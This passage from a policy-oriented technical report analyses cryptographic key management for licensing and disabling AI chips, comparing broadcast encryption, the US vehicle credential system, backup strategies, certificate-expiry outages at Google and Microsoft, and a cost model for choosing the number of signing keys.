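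The number of ciphertexts is at most *r* log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*r*), where *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the number excluded. For 2<sup>22</sup> chips and 1,000 exclusions, this limit is about 12,000.

The second version, called subset difference, uses groups made of one branch minus a smaller branch inside it. Excluding chip 3 from the eight then takes one ciphertext, encrypted for the group of the other seven. In a large fleet, each chip belongs to millions of these groups. Rather than a key for each group, it stores some starting secrets and computes the keys from them with a one-way function. A chip in a fleet of 2<sup>22</sup> needs 1 + 2 + ... + 22 = 253 of these secrets, plus one for when no chips are excluded.

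| For 2<sup>22</sup> chips and 1,000 exclusions | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keys stored in each chip | 23 | 254 |
| Space for 128-bit keys | 368 bytes | 4,064 bytes |
| Ciphertexts in each message | At most about 12,000 | At most 1,999, and about 1,250 on average |
| Size of the ciphertexts, at 16 bytes each | At most 193 kB | At most 32 kB |

Subset difference has much shorter messages than complete subtree, which matters on a DVD. Naor and colleagues calculate that 3 MB of space on a disc could exclude about 250,000 players, compared with 10,000 under the system then in use. *Complete tree subset difference broadcast encryption scheme and its analysis* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, 2012) describes subset difference as the most popular broadcast encryption method. For AI chips, complete subtree may be the better choice, because a data center can easily download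 its 193 kB message, while storing the 254 keys that subset difference requires would take over 32,000 fuses on each chip.

In either version, if the regulator put a customer's 8,192 chips on one branch, excluding them all would count as a single exclusion.

The main weakness is that the sender holds every secret key. In the complete subtree method, that means a file of 8,388,607 keys, or about 134 MB. Someone who copied the file could write messages that unlock any chip, and the regulator couldn't change the keys in chips already sold. Naor and colleagues also describe a version in which the sender needs only public keys, so the regulator could lock the secret keys away after the chips are made.

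However, every chip stores the key for the top of the tree, so a smuggler who broke open one chip and extracted that key could write a message that all the chips, including the excluded ones, could decrypt. To prevent this, the regulator would have to sign each message and have the chips check the signature. That would reintroduce a signing key that a thief could use against the whole fleet.

A regulator can exclude a chip that checks signatures without using broadcast encryption. The regulator could sign a list of the 1,000 excluded device IDs, which would take about 8 kB, and each chip could be programmed not to run if its ID was on the list. Encryption would add protection only if the chip needed the unlocking key for something essential. A DVD player needs the key to decrypt the film, and each new disc can require a new key. An AI chip can do arithmetic without a key, so altered firmware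 could ignore both the key and the list.

Broadcast encryption also licenses chips by default, so a smuggled chip would keep receiving valid messages until someone reported it missing. With individual licenses, someone has to apply for each chip. For these reasons, broadcast encryption seems less useful for licensing than a hash tree.

### The US credential system for vehicles

The nearest precedent for splitting this work among organizations is the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), designed for cars in the United States. The cars broadcast their speed and position up to ten times a second to help prevent collisions, and sign these messages so that other cars can reject false ones. An industry partnership developed the system with the US Department of Transportation, and *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018)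 explains it.

To make a car hard to track, the system gives it at least 20 certificates a week to switch among. At full capacity, it would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles, or 9,500 a second. The largest comparable system the designers knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion a year. The 1,000,000 chips in Petrie's example would need more than twice as many signatures as all 300 million vehicles.

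Separate organizations run the parts of SCMS, so that no single one can track a car.

| Organization | Its job | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Checks that a car is eligible, then shuffles its requests with those of other cars | Can't read the finished certificates |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | Signs the certificates | Doesn't know which car will receive each one |
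| Two linkage authorities | Each supply part of a code for revoking a car's certificates | Neither can link a car's certificates alone |
| Misbehavior authority | Investigates reports of false messages and publishes the revocation list | Needs the other organizations' help to revoke a car |

A chip regulator could similarly have one office decide which chips to license and another sign the licenses. But SCMS divides these jobs mainly to protect privacy, and the division protects less against forgery. Cars accept any unrevoked certificate signed by the pseudonym authority, so anyone who stole that authority's key could forge certificates without the registration authority. To prevent the same kind of forgery, a chip would have to check signatures from both offices.

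The controls on revocation are a better model for limiting the power to switch chips off. The misbehavior authority must get information from four other organizations before it can revoke a car. Brecht and colleagues recommend that these organizations demand signed requests, limit how many they answer, and keep records for auditors. The design also allows several revocation lists, each covering particular vehicles, so a thief who took over the publisher of one list could falsely revoke only those vehicles.

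One entry on the list can cancel years of certificates. Each week, the linkage authorities hash the previous week's secret seed to make a new one, and use it to compute the codes in that week's certificates:

seed for this week = H(authority's ID || seed for last week)

When the misbehavior authority publishes a car's current seeds, other cars can compute the codes for all its later certificates and reject them, but they can't work backward to identify its earlier trips. A list of 10,000 revoked cars would take about 400 kB. Brecht and colleagues noted that frequent renewals could replace the list, since the system could refuse to issue new certificates to revoked cars, but they doubted that cars would connect often enough. Short-lived chip licenses rely on frequent renewals.

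SCMS can also replace a stolen root key without recalling the cars. A group of independent "electors" can vote to add or remove a root by signing a message, and each car checks that enough of them have signed. With 2*n* + 1 electors, the system can tolerate the loss of *n* at once, so with five electors it could survive two thefts. The electors can use different signature algorithms in case someone breaks one algorithm. Governed chips could store the electors' public keys and check the same kind of vote, but a smuggler could keep the signed message from reaching a chip.

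The 300 billion certificates are a design target, so SCMS is better evidence about how to divide the work than about how to operate at that scale. USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet* says that several commercial providers now issue certificates for vehicles on the road. However, *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from the industry association 5GAA, found that the United States and Canada had no common policy for certificate issuers. Some providers had written their own incomplete policies, which 5GAA said was holding back adoption.

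## The administrative cost of many keys

HSMs can sign licenses for millions of chips, so the main practical limit on the number of keys is the work of managing them. Staff must create each key, track its copies, replace it on time and show an auditor how they have used it.

### Tasks that grow with keys and tasks that grow with chips

Organizations usually create an important key at a ceremony. Staff follow a written script in a secure room while an HSM generates the key pair, and witnesses check that nobody makes an extra copy. The organization then appoints custodians, who each hold a smartcard or a share of the key. Whenever a custodian leaves, the organization has to find a successor and issue new cards or shares.

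| Task | What it grows with | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Creating keys | Keys, and how often the regulator replaces them | Generate the keys, but not stand in for the witnesses |
| Backing up keys and testing the backups | Keys that nobody could replace | Schedule the tests |
| Appointing custodians | Keys and staff turnover | Very little |
| Renewing certificates | Keys, and how often their certificates expire | Nearly everything except taking the root key out of storage |
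| Audits | Keys | Compare the HSM's log with the list of licenses, but not inspect the building |
| Recording which key each chip accepts | Chips | Nearly everything |
| Repairs and resales | Chips | Routine cases, but not disputes over who owns a chip |
| Replacing a stolen key | Chips in the compartment | Update the chips that are online |

The number of custodians is the hardest thing to reduce. If each of the example fleet's 400 license-signing keys needs two of three shares, the regulator has 1,200 shares to give out. It could use just 60 people, in 20 teams of three, with each team holding the shares for 20 keys. But a thief who bribed two people on one team would then get 20 keys, which cover 200,000 chips. The 400 compartments would limit that kind of theft no better than 20 large ones.

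The work on chips is larger but easier to automate. Suppose each year repair shops replace 5% of the 4,000,000 chips and owners sell another 2%. That makes 280,000 changes to the records, or about 770 a day. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 39 full-time staff. If software handled 95% of them, two people could do the rest. The regulator would have to do most of this work even with a single key, because it needs to know who owns each chip.

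### The key inventory

In NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, a key starts in a pre-activation state and becomes active when its owner begins to use it. It may later be suspended, deactivated, compromised or destroyed. The part of the guide for organizations that manage keys (Barker and Barker, 2019) also covers inventory management.

A chip regulator would need an inventory of keys and another of chips. Each key's entry would list its purpose, state, expiry date and custodians, and the location of each copy. Each chip's entry would list its device ID, owner, firmware version, root key, compartment and the lowest certificate number it accepts.

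A key's state determines how staff handle it. When the regulator deactivates a license-signing key, it stops signing with the private half but keeps the public half, so that inspectors can still check old licenses. When staff mark a key as compromised, they can search the chip inventory for every chip that still accepts it.

At 200 bytes per chip, the chip inventory for the whole fleet would take up only 800 MB. Keeping it accurate would be harder than storing it. If 0.1% of the entries named the wrong compartment, 4,000 chips would reject the licenses the regulator sent them. Online chips could include their compartment number in their attestations, and software could check for mismatches with the inventory. For offline chips, the regulator would have to rely on inspections and owners' reports.

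Errors are most likely to build up through resales, since a seller may forget to report one. CSET wants a central entity to track chip locations, and that entity could also update a chip's compartment after each sale. It would have to guard the inventory closely, because a smuggler with the stolen key for one compartment could use a copy of the inventory to find out which companies own chips that accept that key.

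A worldwide inventory would be larger than the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity exceeds that of 15 million Nvidia H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 8, 2026, so the total is probably much higher now.

This measures capacity rather than the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, including those that have been retired. For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom. A regulator couldn't build its inventory from estimates like these and would need the chipmakers' production records.

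### Lost keys and backups

A regulator can do as much damage by losing a key as by letting someone steal it. Destroying every license-signing key in Petrie's 2025 off-switch design would permanently disable the chips. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 per chip, that would cost the owners of the example fleet $120 billion. A fire or a failed HSM could have the same result without an attacker.

Most keys in a hierarchy don't need a backup. If staff lose a license-signing key that the root key has certified, they can create another and certify that instead. They would have about a week to do so before the chips' current licenses ran out. NIST also generally advises against backing up private signing keys, with exceptions such as the keys of a certificate authority.

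A regulator needs to back up only the keys whose public halves the chips store permanently, because those keys cannot be replaced. These include the root key and, in a design without a root, every hardwired batch key. A regulator with 80 hardwired batch keys would therefore have to protect 80 sets of backups, while one with 400 license-signing keys under a single root would have to protect only one set.

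To compare ways of backing up a key, suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen each year. Suppose also that these events are independent and that staff replace missing copies once a year.

| Copies of the key | Yearly chance of losing it for good | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One HSM, no backup | 1% | 1% |
| One HSM and one full backup | 0.01% | 2.0% |
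| One HSM and two full backups | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| One HSM and a backup in three shares, any two of which restore the key | 0.0003% | 1.03% |

The divided backup is the best choice. It protects against loss almost as well as two full backups and adds very little to the risk of theft, because a thief would need two of the shares. The shares have to be in different buildings, or one fire could destroy them all.

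Encrypting the backups helps only if the encryption is strong and staff keep the password somewhere else. The AMI test key that leaked on GitHub was in an encrypted file, but Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* reports that the password had four characters. A computer can quickly try all of the roughly 81 million four-character passwords that can be typed on an ordinary keyboard. If staff forget a strong password, they lose the backup.

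Staff also need to test that they can restore a key. If one backup in 20 were unreadable, the chance of losing a key with one full backup would be about 0.06% a year, six times the figure in the table. But each test brings the key out of storage, so the regulator should run tests under the same supervision as a creation ceremony.

### The 2025 Chromecast outage

A forgotten expiry date can disable devices even when nobody has lost or stolen a key. Around March 9, 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast and its Chromecast Audio, which play video and music from a phone, stopped working for users around the world. The error message described the user's Chromecast as an "untrusted device" (Cluley, 2025, *Chromecast chaos*).

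Users and independent researchers traced the Chromecast fault to an intermediate certificate that had expired after ten years, according to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch*. Apparently nobody had renewed it. The devices' own keys were fine, but the devices could no longer prove they were genuine because that certificate sat above them in the chain.

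The repair itself was simple. Google issued a new certificate for the same intermediate key, valid until 2045. Since the key hadn't changed, Google didn't have to replace the certificate inside each device. Getting the new certificate to the devices took longer, as the updates from Google (2025) show:

- **March 10:** Google acknowledged the problem and told users not to reset their devices.
- **March 11:** It said it had found the cause.
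- **March 13:** It began sending out the fix, which reached only devices that were online.
- **March 17:** It said the problem was fixed, except for people who had reset their devices and now couldn't set them up again.
- **March 20:** An app update for those people reached all users.

Google didn't say how many devices had failed. Guesses on its support forum ranged from hundreds of thousands to 100 million.

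Some users set up their devices by turning their phone's clock back to a date before March 9. A smuggler might do the same to keep using an expired license-signing key.

Because the devices depended on the same intermediate certificate, they all failed at once. If a chip regulator had 400 license-signing keys, missing one renewal would stop only 10,000 chips, but the regulator would have many more renewals to track. With 30-day certificates, it would have about 4,900 renewals a year. If staff missed one in 10,000, a compartment would stop about once every two years. The regulator could avoid most of these outages by having software issue the next certificate well before the current one expires and alert someone outside the licensing office if the renewal fails.

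### Replacing Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft planned for a much larger replacement and handled it better. Its Secure Boot certificates rank below the manufacturer's Platform Key in each PC. The Platform Key approves a key exchange key (KEK), which approves changes to the firmware's two lists of software, one allowed to start and one blocked.

Microsoft had given all PC makers the same three certificates since Windows 8. The first expired on June 24, 2026, the second on June 27 and the third on October 19. More than one billion devices were involved, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

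Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC that missed the deadline still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates, but can't get new protections for the startup process, including revocations. A missed renewal was therefore far less disruptive for PC owners than for Chromecast owners. A chip regulator could treat expired firmware certificates the same way, but not expired license-signing certificates, because expiry limits the damage from a stolen license-signing key only if chips stop accepting its certificate on time.

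There were only three certificates to replace, so nearly all of the work came from the number and variety of PCs. Each manufacturer had to sign the new KEK with its Platform Key, and Microsoft had to collect the signed files. A manufacturer that had lost its Platform Key couldn't have signed. Microsoft's project log (Microsoft, 2026) lists more than two dozen guides, scripts, software updates and question sessions between November 2025 and July 2026.

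Microsoft's *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026) describes how the company installed new certificates on its own Windows devices, which number about 500,000. In 2024, it began identifying device models that might have trouble with the update and testing them in a laboratory. It then tried the update on about 35,000 devices, and it succeeded on 95% of them. The full rollout started in February 2026 with the models least likely to fail. After 70 days, 86% of the devices had the new certificates, and by August 97% did.

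That is at most 43,000 devices a week in the first 70 days, since some of them came from the factory with the new certificates. A regulator that re-keyed 50,000 chips a week would therefore be slightly faster than Microsoft was on machines it owned and could monitor. Microsoft also had years to prepare, whereas a regulator responding to a theft would have to start at once.

The remaining 3% were about 15,000 devices, including meeting-room systems and virtual machines. In the example fleet, the same share would be 120,000 chips, even if no owner refused the update.

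Other organizations also had machines that did not fully update. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes an administrator with roughly 700 HP laptops that accepted the new list of approved software but not the new KEK. HP staff suggested several remedies, and updating one machine to the latest firmware made no difference. Some PCs will never get the certificates because their manufacturers have stopped supporting them. Microsoft also excludes its own Surface models that first came with Windows 8, such as the Surface Pro 3.

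A separate set of certificates, which PCs use to check that they have reached the real Windows Update servers, will also need replacing because they expire in May and June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*.

### Choosing the number of keys

A regulator can estimate the best number of keys by adding the expected harm from thefts to the cost of running the keys. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of chips a thief can use, so that 20,000 chips do four times as much harm as 10,000. This is a rough way to reflect the extra danger of large clusters. The yearly cost is then:

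pK × a(N/K)<sup>2</sup> + cK = paN<sup>2</sup>/K + cK

*N* is the number of chips, *K* is the number of keys, and each key covers *N*/*K* chips. *p* is the yearly chance that someone steals a given key, *a* is the harm in dollars per chip squared, and *c* is the yearly cost of running one key. Adding keys reduces the first term on the right and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

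K = N√(pa/c)

Take 4,000,000 chips, a 1% chance of theft, harm of $0.05 per chip squared, and a cost of $200,000 per key. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good evidence for the value of *a* in particular. They give:

K = 4,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.05 / 200,000) = 200

With 200 keys, the regulator would spend $40 million a year running them and expect $40 million a year of harm from thefts. With one key, the expected harm would be $8 billion a year, because a single theft would do $800 billion of harm.

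The regulator doesn't need to find the exact number. With either 100 or 400 keys, the total would be $100 million, only 25% more than the minimum. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If *a* were ten times larger, the best number would rise to about 630, and if it were ten times smaller, it would fall to about 63.

The best size for a compartment is √(c/pa), or 20,000 chips, however large the fleet is. A fleet of 15 million chips would therefore need 750 keys. If harm depends on computing power, it makes sense to measure both the fleet and its compartments in H100 equivalents, so a compartment of newer chips would contain fewer chips.

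If automating the work with software cut the cost of each key from $200,000 to $50,000, the best number of keys would double to 400. At $2,000 per key, it would be 2,000.

The case for many keys depends on large thefts being disproportionately harmful. If each stolen chip instead did a fixed amount of harm, *b*, the yearly cost would be:

pK × bN/K + cK = pbN + cK

The expected harm is now the same for any number of keys, so one key is cheapest. The same reasoning applies to lost keys if each disabled chip costs its owner a fixed amount.

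The formula also assumes that staff guard each of 400 keys as carefully as they would guard a single key. Overstretched staff might skip checks or leave copies in the wrong place, which would make each key easier to steal. The table compares a constant 1% risk with two ways the risk might rise. In both, the risk reaches 2% at 200 keys.

| Keys | Chips per key | Yearly cost if *p* stays at 1% | If *p* = 1% × (1 + K/200) | If *p* = 1% × (1 + (K/200)<sup>2</sup>) |
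|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| 50 | 80,000 | $170 million | $210 million | $180 million |
| 100 | 40,000 | $100 million | $140 million | $120 million |
| 141 | 28,000 | $85 million | $125 million | $113 million |
| 200 | 20,000 | $80 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| 400 | 10,000 | $100 million | $140 million | $180 million |

If the risk of mistakes rises linearly with the number of keys, mistakes cost an extra $40 million a year, but the best number of keys is still 200. The extra cost is the same at every *K* because the added risk from each new key exactly cancels the benefit of smaller compartments. If the risk rises faster than linearly, the best number falls to 141. A regulator that sees errors increasing sharply as it adds keys should therefore stop adding them until it has more staff or better software.

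Making each key harder to steal can be worth more than adding keys. If using a key requires two of its three shares, the yearly risk of the key being stolen falls to about 0.03%, assuming thefts of shares are independent. Even if this doubled the cost of each key to $400,000, the best number of keys would be about 24, and the total cost would be about $20 million, a quarter of the total with 200 ordinary keys. But each key would cover about 167,000 chips, so a regulator that couldn't tolerate even a rare theft of that size would want more keys.

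A single cause that had a 0.1% chance each year of exposing every key would add $800 million a year to every row of the table, ten times the lowest total. A regulator with a few hundred keys would do better to spend its next dollar on keeping those keys in separate HSMs and buildings, under separate administrators, than on creating more keys.
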